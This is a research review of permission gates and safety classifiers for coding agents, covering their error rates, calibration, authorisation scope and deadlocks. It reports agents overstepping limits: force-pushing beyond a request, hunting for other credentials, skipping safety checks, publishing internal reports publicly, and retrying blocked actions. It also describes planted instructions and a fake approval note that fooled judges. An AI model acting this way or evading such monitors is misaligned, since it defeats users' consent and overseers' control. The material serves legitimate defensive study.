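The reasoning stage released about 95% of the legitimate actions that the filter had flagged, and about 11% of the overeager ones. Releasing flagged actions at random would have released the same share of both, so the reasoning distinguishes legitimate actions from overeager ones. However, the reasoning stage also more than doubled the misses on real overeager actions.

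The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-block rate. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%, compared with about 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-block rate. (The filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so the figures may be averages over repeated runs.) The 52 actions also exclude violations that nobody noticed, because an action entered the set only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards.

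In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for review), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the history on the server. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user had not mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

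### How small rates add up

Even a false-block rate of 0.4% makes a false block likely in a long task, because the task contains many checked calls. If each call has a 0.4% chance of a false block, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 200 calls is 1 − 0.996^200, or 55%. The fast filter alone would produce an average of 17 false blocks in the same run. Keeping the chance of any false block in 200 calls below 5% would require a false-block rate of about 1 in 3,900.

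In practice, false blocks are unlikely to be independent, because an agent often issues several similar commands in a row. This clustering leaves more runs with no false blocks and concentrates the blocks in the rest. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of auto mode sessions included a denial. That figure includes correct denials, and sessions vary greatly in length.

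Most of a gate's blocks can be false even when its false-block rate is low, because violations are rare. Nobody has published the real violation rate for auto mode, but suppose it is 1 in 1,000 checked calls. Out of 100,000 checked calls, a gate with auto mode's error rates would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. The gate would also let a violation through in about 3% of 200-call runs.

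Errors also add up within a single action when a gate checks it against many rules. Beno's gate had 23 rules that could stop an action. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, a model called Jev 1.14 raised a false alarm on 2.5% of the rule checks that should have passed. These alarms interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. If they had been independent and evenly spread, they would have interrupted 44%.

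### Setting a threshold from known violations

Developers can choose a threshold by looking at how known violations score. Conformal calibration is a way of doing this that comes with a guarantee:

1. Collect n violating actions, have the judge score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply n + 1 by the target miss rate and round down to a whole number k.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score.

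If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The gate misses the violation only if its score is below the k-th lowest example score. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than the target. This limit holds even for a poor judge, but the threshold will then be low and the gate will make many false blocks.

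When k rounds down to zero, the gate has to block everything and the guarantee is empty. For a 5% target, this happens with fewer than 19 examples. It happened when Ray calibrated 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face planted instructions. Ray used 97 ordinary user requests as legitimate items and 35 attackers' goals as violations, then repeatedly split the data in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Each half contained at most 18 violations, so k was at most 19 times 5%, or 0.95, which rounds down to zero. All 23 calibrated gates blocked everything, and would have done so even with a perfect judge.

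At a 10% target, the method sets the threshold at the lowest-scoring violation in the calibration half. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed about 1% of violations and blocked 78% of legitimate requests. The judges saw only instructions, without tool calls or history, so the false-block figure may not apply to a deployed gate.

The guarantee from conformal calibration also holds only on average over possible sets of examples. With 19 examples and a 5% target, there is a 38% chance (0.95 to the power of 19) that the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 5%. Tong and colleagues give a minimum of 59 examples for 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, because 59 is the smallest number for which this chance drops below 5%. Anthropic's set has 52 overeager actions, so even a perfect result on it would not show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 5%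 of such actions.

Longer runs require more violating examples. To keep the chance of any violation in a run below 5%, Ray divides this 5% by the number of steps. For 200 steps, this gives 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 violating examples. Calibrating on whole runs brings the minimum back to 19, but the recorded runs must then resemble future runs from beginning to end.

None of these guarantees holds if an attacker can change what the judge reads. Ray added a 16-token note to each of the 35 violations, claiming prior approval from an administrator, and kept the threshold at 50 out of 100. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 23% to 80%.

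### Seeing what a command does

A shell command can run code that its text does not show. For instance, "make clean" runs whatever commands a project's Makefile lists under "clean", which might delete temporary files or the source code. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

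A gate that reads only the request and the command gets the same input for the harmful twin and the safe one, so it cannot do better than blocking at random. One such gate, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of the safe ones. When a language-model approver read the whole conversation instead of the command alone, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but false blocks on the safe twins rose from 52.0% to 61.8%.

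Wu and colleagues then gave the approver a short report of each command's effects. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container without network access, and lists the files the command changed, the connections it tried to make and the credentials it read. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the snapshot. With these reports, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but false blocks stayed at 61.8%.

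Caper's method works for effects that stay inside the container. It cannot reverse a message that has already reached another server, so the researchers turned the network off. They did not test tools that detect the sandbox and behave well inside it.

### Writing down what the user authorised

Even a full account of an action's effects does not show whether the user wanted them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this missing information about consent directly in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks from AmPermBench, a benchmark of operations work such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Its requests are deliberately ambiguous, but each task has an answer key that lists what the agent may change.

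Claude Code's permission checker let through 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorised ones. The corresponding rates were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. Each product's two error rates add up to 91%, 103% and 111% respectively, close to the 100% expected from random blocking. The samples are small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. In repeat runs of those 24 under the original requests, the checker missed between 10 and 16.

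Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user had not stated this limit, and the checker approved deleting someone else's. A checker can avoid such misses by blocking every action the user has not spelled out, but it then also blocks legitimate work.

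If the problem is missing information, a stronger model should not solve it. Yang and colleagues resubmitted the recorded actions to a stronger model from each vendor. Missed violations rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer at the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Claude Code's false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

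Next, the researchers added one sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to the user Alex and to the authentication component. On the same recorded actions, both error rates fell.

| Permission checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
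|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Tool outputs, which supplied facts about the target, helped only when the scope was explicit. In a common test with nine models, adding tool outputs to the original requests left the miss rate about the same, at 62% with them and 58% without. When the scope was stated, the miss rate was 2% with tool outputs and 9% without. For example, a checker can't apply the rule that an agent may cancel only Alex's jobs if it sees a job number but no owner. On job cancellations, the miss rate was 60% with the scope alone and 4% with both the scope and tool outputs.

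Some errors remained even when the checker identified the scope correctly. Codex rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. Better information cannot correct these errors, because they come from how Codex combines the two ratings.

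The scope statements also changed what the agents proposed. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Stating the scope thus improved both safety and progress, which moving a threshold cannot do.

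These gains are probably close to a best case. The researchers wrote the scope statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct, but a real user may not think of every limit in advance. The researchers also did not test partial or mistaken statements, or attackers who adapt to the checker.

Beno's results suggest the same thing and have a similar weakness. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule cut Jev's miss rate from 10.7% to 1.8% and its rate of interrupting harmless actions from 30.6% to 4.8%. But the additions spelled out distinctions that the labellers had used and the short definitions had left out. The tool calls were also synthetic, and Beno works for a company that is building a product around these rules.

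Anthropic has since given auto mode's classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, and its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### The same operation with and without permission

A test of authorisation should include the same action in both permitted and forbidden cases. Otherwise a gate can score well by learning that certain actions, such as refunds, are dangerous. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which changing one field turns the same request from permitted to forbidden. Without information about who had authorised what, ten leading models carried out the request in both scenarios in 55% of the pairs, and made the right choice in both in only 5.8%.

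Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested guardrails that were given the relevant evidence. They placed each of 50 operations in two lawful and two forbidden contexts. A refund, for example, is lawful while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts and initially agreed on 186. The main test used 160 of the 200, half lawful and half forbidden.

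Two of the eight guardrails, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, made no errors. Evidently, a guardrail can keep both false blocks and missed violations close to zero when its input contains the policy and the evidence. The other six were well short of that. Qwen3.5-9B allowed 6 of the 80 forbidden operations and blocked 15 of the 80 lawful ones. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content and has no rules about permission, allowed every lawful operation and 72 of the forbidden ones.

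A low miss rate can also come from a malfunctioning gate. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-9B had to return a detailed review in a fixed format, and the harness failed closed, meaning it blocked the operation if it could not read the review. None of the 80 forbidden operations got through, but 58 were blocked only because the review was unreadable, and only 10 of the 80 lawful operations ran. When the researchers forced the model's output into the right format, 71 lawful operations ran and still no forbidden ones did, so the false-block rate fell from 88% to 11%.

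Jing and colleagues also tested what happens when several reviewers must all approve a request. They used 1,215 requests from the public examples of two policy engines, which are programs that compute permissions from formal rules and so supply the correct answers. Adding a reviewer in this arrangement can only block more actions, whereas auto mode's reasoning stage can only release them.

| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
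|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding the larger Qwen model to the smaller one removed 260 wrong approvals and 8 lawful ones. Compared with the larger model alone, the same pair removed no wrong approvals and blocked 109 more lawful requests. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to the larger model removed its only wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests, raising the false-block rate from 1.3% to 23.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the one wrong approval would do. All these tests score one decision at a time, so they don't show how an agent would respond to the extra refusals.

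## What the agent does after a block

In a real run, the agent sees each refusal and chooses its next action in response, so a gate's effect depends on more than its error rates. Even a correct block can lead to harm if the agent then proposes a second violation that the gate misses.

### Five responses to a refusal

An agent can respond to a refusal by taking a safer route, asking the user, repeating the action, trying another prohibited action or giving up. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex responds when a reviewer model refuses to let it act outside its sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Codex took a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Across the internal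 deployment, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

Small models often repeat the refused action. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks, with a gate that checked each call against formal rules. When the gate reported only that a call had not run, the models made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, so more than a third of the blocks were repeats. When the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm, the models made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions. The share of refused actions that the models later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. It stayed low partly because many refused actions had no permitted version. For example, telecom agents kept calling tools that only the customer could use.

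The models completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. The loss from bare refusals is statistically significant, but the gain from explanations is not. An explanation could also help an agent get around the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of the five models, judged all the runs, including its own. It found that agents had broken the written policy in 5.6% of runs with bare refusals and 6.5% with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

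A refusal can also name a permitted next step. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the liveness-enforcing shield described earlier to language-model agents. If a company's travel rules require an agent to check the distance before booking a trip, and the agent tries to book first, the refusal includes the exact call that checks the distance. MENTOR also makes it harder for the agent to give up by refusing the call that ends the run while a required step is outstanding, up to a limit on the number of calls.

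Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five of five attempts. On retail tasks, Google's Gemma 4 scored 16% without a gate, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. AgentSpec blocked calls without suggesting a next step. The researchers generated both gates' rules with the same process, so much of the difference probably comes from MENTOR's guidance on what to do next, although the two gates also interpret tool outputs differently. On a set of 47 operations tasks, a gate that used a language model as judge lowered Gemma's score from 51% to 28%.

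Some harnesses end the run at the first detected attack, so the agent cannot recover. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents completed noticeably fewer legitimate tasks under this approach, while returning feedback to the agent improved both safety and task completion.

The most dangerous response to a block is to try a different violation. Anthropic has described several cases in which an agent hit an obstacle and then tried something worse, although the obstacles were ordinary failures rather than refusals by a gate. After an authentication error, one agent searched environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. Another retried a failed deployment with a flag that skipped the safety check. In a case Anthropic published later, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

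A gate's refusal could prompt the same behaviour, so both companies include instructions with the refusal. Auto mode tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative and must otherwise stop and ask.

### Why ungated recordings are not enough

Developers can test a gate with little effort by scoring the actions in recordings of runs that had no gate. Ray's Proposition 2 shows that developers cannot always tell from such recordings how much a gate will have to block.

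The proof compares two systems, A and B, that each run for two steps. The judge gives every action the same score, so its scores carry no information. In both systems, the first proposal is a violation with probability q, and if the gate allows the first proposal, the second is harmless. Without a gate, every proposal goes through, so A and B produce the same traces and scores with the same probabilities.

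The systems differ only after a block. In A, the next proposal is harmless. In B, it is a violation with probability p.

Suppose the gate must let no violation through. It cannot distinguish good first proposals from bad ones, so it has to block the first step every time. In A, it can then allow the second step, but in B it has to block that as well. The expected number of harmless actions blocked in each run is:

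- A: 1 − q
- B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

If q is 10% and p is 50%, the gate blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run in A and 1.4 in B. The ungated recordings contain no information about p, however many there are, because p describes what happens after a block. The difference would disappear with a perfect judge, because the gate would never need to block a harmless action in either system.

Ray also works through an invented example with an informative judge. The first proposal gets a high risk score 40% of the time, and 80% of these high-scoring proposals are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. The run ends once the gate allows a proposal, so without blocking, 44% of runs contain a violation.

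If the agent stopped after a block, blocking the high-scoring proposals would cut the share of runs with a violation to 12%. Instead, the agent makes a second proposal, which is a violation 60% of the time. This proposal always gets a low score, so a gate with a fixed threshold lets it through, and 36% of runs still contain a violation.

A gate that remembers its earlier decisions can block fewer harmless proposals. After blocking a high-scoring proposal, it can block the low-scoring follow-up too, but if the blocked proposal was low-scoring, it can allow the follow-up, which is a violation only 2% of the time. To keep violations to 5% of runs, it has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for a gate that applies the same threshold rule at every step.

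### When a block is worth making

In Ray's model, the best gate takes the agent's likely response into account. It blocks a proposal exactly when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the current proposal is a violation, λ is the loss from letting a violation through, and w is the loss from blocking a harmless action. The left side is therefore the expected immediate benefit of blocking minus its expected immediate loss. Γ, which Ray calls the continuation gap, is the expected loss over the rest of the run after a block, minus the same loss after allowing the action. These future losses include later violations and later false blocks.

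Suppose a violation is 20 times as bad as a false block, so λ is 20 and w is 1. If blocking has no effect on the rest of the run, Γ is 0 and the gate should block when p is at least 1/21, or about 5%. This is the fixed threshold of the static frontier in the previous section. If a block tends to provoke risky retries that add 2 to the expected future loss, Γ is 2 and the threshold rises to 3/21, or about 14%. If a block instead prompts the agent to ask a question that prevents later mistakes, Γ is negative and the threshold falls. At Γ = −0.5, it is about 2%.

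The right threshold therefore depends on the agent as well as the judge. Changing the agent's model or the wording of the refusal can change Γ even if the judge's error rates on a fixed set of actions stay the same. Estimating Γ requires runs in which the gate blocks actions, or a model of how the agent responds to blocks.

### Running the agent with the gate on

Ray ran such closed-loop tests on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. Each condition had 949 episodes across banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. In every episode, an attacker had planted instructions in data the agent might read. The strict gate used Qwen2.5-3B as its judge and a threshold of 50 out of 100. The lighter gate used Qwen2.5-7B and a threshold of 70.

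| Condition | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 25.4% | 0% |
| Lighter gate | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |
| Strict gate | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but the agent completed 29% fewer tasks. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The share of blocked calls did not predict how much work was lost. On banking tasks, the strict gate blocked 91% of calls, but task completion only fell from 38.2% to 37.5%. On office tasks, it blocked 85% of calls, and completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. No attack had succeeded on the office tasks even without a gate, so the gate lowered completion there with no measured reduction in successful attacks.

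Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. Ray reran the banking, Slack and travel tasks and compared each of the 389 combinations of user task and attack with and without a gate. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. The lighter gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it, so 51 outcomes changed for a net reduction of 7 successful attacks.

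Ray's explanation is that blocking one action diverts the agent into a different sequence of actions in which the attack succeeds. The planted instruction may still be in the agent's context after a block, so the agent can try again with an action that the judge scores lower.

Some of these differences are probably noise, because the model service behaved differently from run to run. On the same 389 combinations, 45 attacks succeeded in Ray's first ungated run and 38 in the second. On travel tasks, the lighter gate blocked nothing in the main test, yet successful attacks rose from 8 to 9 and task completion fell from 10.7% to 9.3%. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes later behaviour. This claim is too strong without comparing two ungated runs pair by pair to see how many outcomes change by chance.

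### What trips auto mode's limits

Claude Code's auto mode uses what Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the denial to the agent as a tool result and continues the run. In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, the result included the classifier's reason. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in most sessions since version 2.1.208 the result contains only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Sankar and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out the reason could lead agents to repeat blocked actions more often, although they tested much smaller models.

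Auto mode pauses after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total carries on through the session.

Scattered false blocks would rarely reach either limit. If errors were independent, at auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take an average of 20/0.004, or 5,000 checked calls. The chance of reaching 20 within 1,000 calls would be about one in 100 million. Three false blocks in a row would take an average of about 16 million calls. Correct blocks also count towards the limits. At the previous section's assumed rate of one violation per 1,000 calls, they would reduce the average wait for 20 blocks only to about 4,100 calls.

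When a session reaches a limit early, the likely cause is therefore either correlated errors or an agent that keeps overreaching. Errors are correlated when the classifier lacks a fact that matters to many actions. For example, if it doesn't know that a server belongs to the user's company, it may block every upload to that server. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the user's infrastructure.

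Retries also make errors correlated. Suppose the classifier falsely blocks 0.4% of fresh actions, but the agent retries each blocked action in a similar form and the classifier blocks half of these retries. The chance that a fresh action starts a run of three blocks is 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1%. The session would then reach the limit about once every 1,000 calls, instead of once every 16 million if errors were independent.

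The limits matter for safety because each retry gives the classifier another chance to wrongly allow an action. The classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If an agent made three such attempts and the misses were independent, at least one would get through 43% of the time. With 20 attempts, the figure would be 98%. Similar attempts probably produce similar decisions, which would lower these figures, but an agent that varies its approach may come closer to them.

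Codex instead stops the current turn after 3 consecutive denials or 10 denials in the last 50 reviews. If every tenth reviewed action is a forbidden attempt and the reviewer catches them all, there are at most 5 denials in any 50 reviews, so Codex's limit never stops the agent. Auto mode's running total would stop the same agent after about 200 checked calls, but in a very long session, scattered false blocks alone can reach that total.

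### Asking a person, stopping or carrying on

When an interactive session reaches a limit, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions, so progress depends on someone being there to answer. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Asking the user works well for correlated errors if the user can supply the missing fact. The classifier reads the user's messages, so a sentence such as "that server is ours" could prevent a series of false blocks. If the agent has been overreaching, the user can correct it or end the task.

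Nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, so Anthropic's original design ended the process at either limit. This caps the number of attempts an overreaching agent can make, but it also abandons the task when the blocks were false and can leave work half done. For example, ending the process does not close a firewall port that the agent opened for maintenance.

Anthropic has since changed this rule. Its documentation now says that when an unattended run reaches a limit, the harness refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. The agent can then finish parts of the task that don't depend on the refused action, or close the port it opened. But the denial limits no longer cap the number of attempts. An overreaching agent can keep looking for an action the classifier misses, and an agent stuck in a livelock can keep spending money until it gives up or some other limit stops it.

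A harness can also stop one action without stopping the run. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that returns corrective feedback and allows a set number of retries. If the agent still hasn't fixed the problem, the gate permanently blocks that call and sends a person the full history, including the feedback from each failed attempt.

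## How gates bring work to a standstill

Limits on denials and retries end a stalled run early, but they do not remove the cause. Many stalls have little to do with how well the gate judges actions, so a more accurate gate would not prevent them. Five causes recur in the research.

| Cause | What happens | Kind of stall |
|---|---|---|
| Circular wait | The gate demands evidence that only the blocked action could produce | Deadlock |
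| Lost acknowledgement | An action may have taken effect, but no confirmation arrives, and the gate forbids repeating it | Dead end |
| Unlimited retries | A check fails, the harness asks the model again, and nothing caps the number of attempts | Livelock |
| Malformed request | The work is sound, but the agent cannot describe it in the form the gate requires | Livelock, then a dead end when the agent gives up |
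| Failed stop signal | The run ends before the work is done, or continues after it should have ended | Dead end or livelock |

### Circular waits

Suppose a team tries out new versions on a staging server, and a gate allows a new version to be deployed there only after it has passed its tests on that server. The tests cannot run until the version is deployed.

```
deploy to staging ---waits for---> gate's approval
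        ^                                |
        |                            waits for
    waits for                            |
        |                                v
        +---------------------- staging test report
```

Computer scientists call this a wait-for graph. Each item here waits for exactly one other, so the closed loop is a deadlock. The designer has to remove an arrow, for example by running the tests on a private copy of the server.

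*Before Agents Act* (2026) describes a cyclic admission deadlock. In its example, an agent needs a snapshot lock on a database to verify that the copies match, but the lock is available only once they match. The paper also describes an infinite regress, in which every diagnostic check first requires another check of equal or greater consequence. These checks never form a loop, but the agent uses up its budget before it reaches any basic evidence.

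Agents that wait for each other can deadlock. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a rule that prevents this. When one agent sends a request to a sleeping agent, the recipient wakes up and stops waiting for whatever it was waiting for, so the agents never end up waiting for each other in a loop.

Some apparent deadlocks occur because agents choose to wait, not because of a circular dependency. *DPBench* (2026) had five agents compete for shared resources without communicating, and counted deadlocks in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. The agents mostly waited by default even though a permitted step was available, rather than each holding a resource that another needed. Three rounds of discussion before acting cut the highest rate from 90% to zero.

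A gate that breaks down can also create a circular wait. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a language model checks every tool call, and the gate fails closed, so it denies every call on the system while the model is unavailable. If restarting the model requires a tool call, the gate denies that call too, and only someone outside the gate can end the outage. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that failing closed is still the only acceptable default where regulation requires the checks, and recommends backup systems and health monitoring. For robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that halting everything during a time-critical operation may itself cause failures.

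### Lost acknowledgements

An agent sends a payment and the connection times out. The agent sees the same error whether or not the payment went through. If it sends the payment again, it may pay twice, but if it waits, the payment may never be made.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) simulated such faults. When a write had succeeded but its acknowledgement never arrived, six frontier models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually read the record back before acting. A misleading server error raised this to 8%. Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement and 47% after a misleading error.

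Reading back fails when the original write is slow. The agent finds no record, sends the write again, and then both writes take effect. In 297 episodes of this kind, the agent repeated the write within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these ended in a duplicate. In another 84 episodes the agent never repeated it, and nearly all of these ended with exactly one write. But when the original request was lost, agents could only complete the task by sending it again, and they completed it 99% of the time.

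A gate that forbids a second attempt until it has proof that the first one failed is safe, but it may wait forever. A better judge cannot help, because the evidence is the same whether the first attempt failed or succeeded. A common solution is to change the tool so that each request carries a unique identifier and the server ignores repeats. The agent can then repeat the request safely.

### Retry loops without a limit

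In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool indefinitely. Their analyser flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was unlimited retries after a failure.

The planner in LiteRAG, one of the projects, prompts a model for a plan and checks the reply. If the reply is unreadable or the plan fails the check, the program prompts the model again, with no cap on attempts, time or tokens. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. Each pass makes the conversation longer, which adds to the cost and could eventually fill the model's context window. The conversation grew this way in 19 of the 68 loops.

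Popular agent frameworks offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers sometimes leave them out or put them in the wrong place. For example, an evaluator might send work back to an agent until the evaluator approves it, with a limit of ten turns per attempt. Each attempt ends, but nothing limits the number of attempts.

Hou and colleagues did not count a loop as bounded if it ends only when the model stops calling tools, since nothing guarantees that the model will stop. Their study identifies where runaway loops are possible but does not measure how often they happen. It also leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, such as repeatedly rewording a blocked command.

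### LoopSkill's identity checks

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a gate that stalled on malformed requests. It describes a control plane of the same name for coding agents, which is software that tracks a job's official status and decides when it may advance. LoopSkill is meant to catch mismatches, such as when an agent reports that its tests passed but they ran on an older version of the code, or when a reviewer approves a different patch with the same filename.

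Only one component, the State Gateway, can change the official record. A job goes through these steps:

1. An agent called the Controller asks the gateway to prepare an assignment. The gateway records the goal, the recipient and a digest of the instructions. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file changes.
2. The Controller sends the assignment and records the identifier of the task this creates.
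3. A second agent, the Worker, edits the code. The runtime, the ordinary software that runs the protocol, captures the complete set of changes, and the Worker submits a report that refers to them by digest.
4. The gateway accepts the report only if it matches the assignment, the task, the changes and the current version of the record.
5. A Reviewer, which may not edit the code, receives its own assignment and goes through the same steps.
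6. To finalise the job, the harness pauses the timer that keeps restarting the loop, and the gateway checks that the timer has paused.

LoopSkill fails closed. If two identifiers disagree, the gateway is supposed to reject the request and leave the record unchanged. If a reply goes missing, the Controller may look up the original assignment but may not send a new one. These checks establish that all parties are referring to the same patch, but they don't establish whether the patch works.

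Zhao and colleagues evaluate LoopSkill on four axes. Safety means the record never advances without current, matching evidence. Liveness means a legitimate job reaches finalisation within its time limit. Efficacy means the patch passes hidden tests. Cost covers the time and opportunities the protocol uses up. If the gateway rejects the report on a correct patch, the job succeeds on efficacy but fails on liveness.

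### The LoopSkill trial

The trial used 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues with tests that check the fix. Zhao and colleagues ran each task in three arms and gave every run 1,800 seconds, including any time spent on the protocol.

| Arm | Correct patches | Finalised jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 14 of 20 (70%) | Not applicable |
| Coding agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 (58%) | Not applicable |
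| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 (37%) | 0 of 19 |

The researchers left two runs unscored, one because of exposure to an earlier solution and one because of exposure to private material.

On the 18 tasks scored in both arms, the agent with a reviewer solved four that LoopSkill did not, and LoopSkill alone solved none. With only four differences, an exact test gives p = 0.125. The plain agent beat LoopSkill on six tasks and lost on none, which gives p = 0.03.

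Neither p-value supports a firm conclusion, because Zhao and colleagues cut the trial short after seeing interim results. They had planned 140 runs, covering 60 tasks in the LoopSkill and reviewer arms and 20 of those tasks in the plain arm. They kept only those 20 tasks, which they had chosen earlier without looking at outcomes. The result goes against their own system, so they are unlikely to have stopped early to make it look better, but the trial is still exploratory. The platform's memory also stayed on, so one run could affect a later run on the same task.

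The liveness result depends less on these comparisons. LoopSkill finalised none of 19 jobs. If it had a 15% chance of finalising each one, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so its true rate under these conditions was probably below 15%. The rate might be higher on longer jobs, where the fixed overhead of starting the protocol matters less, but longer jobs also give the protocol more chances to fail.

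### Where the jobs stopped

Zhao and colleagues sorted the 19 failures into four categories, using the status label with which each job ended.

| Category | Jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation and identity | 6 | The gateway rejected the opening request, or a task identifier did not arrive in time |
| Changes and report | 8 | The report referred to the code changes with the wrong kind of digest |
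| Transport and recovery | 3 | Nobody could confirm in time what had happened to an assignment already sent |
| Start-up and policy | 2 | A Worker broke the start-up protocol, or an agent tried to read a forbidden path |

The researchers devised these categories after seeing the labels, so they describe where each job stopped but don't prove why. Most of the failures in the largest category involved malformed requests. LoopSkill uses separate digests for an evidence file, the complete changes and the report, and the model had to put each in the correct field. In several cases the patch existed but the gateway rejected the report about it. The three transport failures involved lost acknowledgements. LoopSkill avoided sending the work twice, but time ran out before it could establish what had happened to the first assignment.

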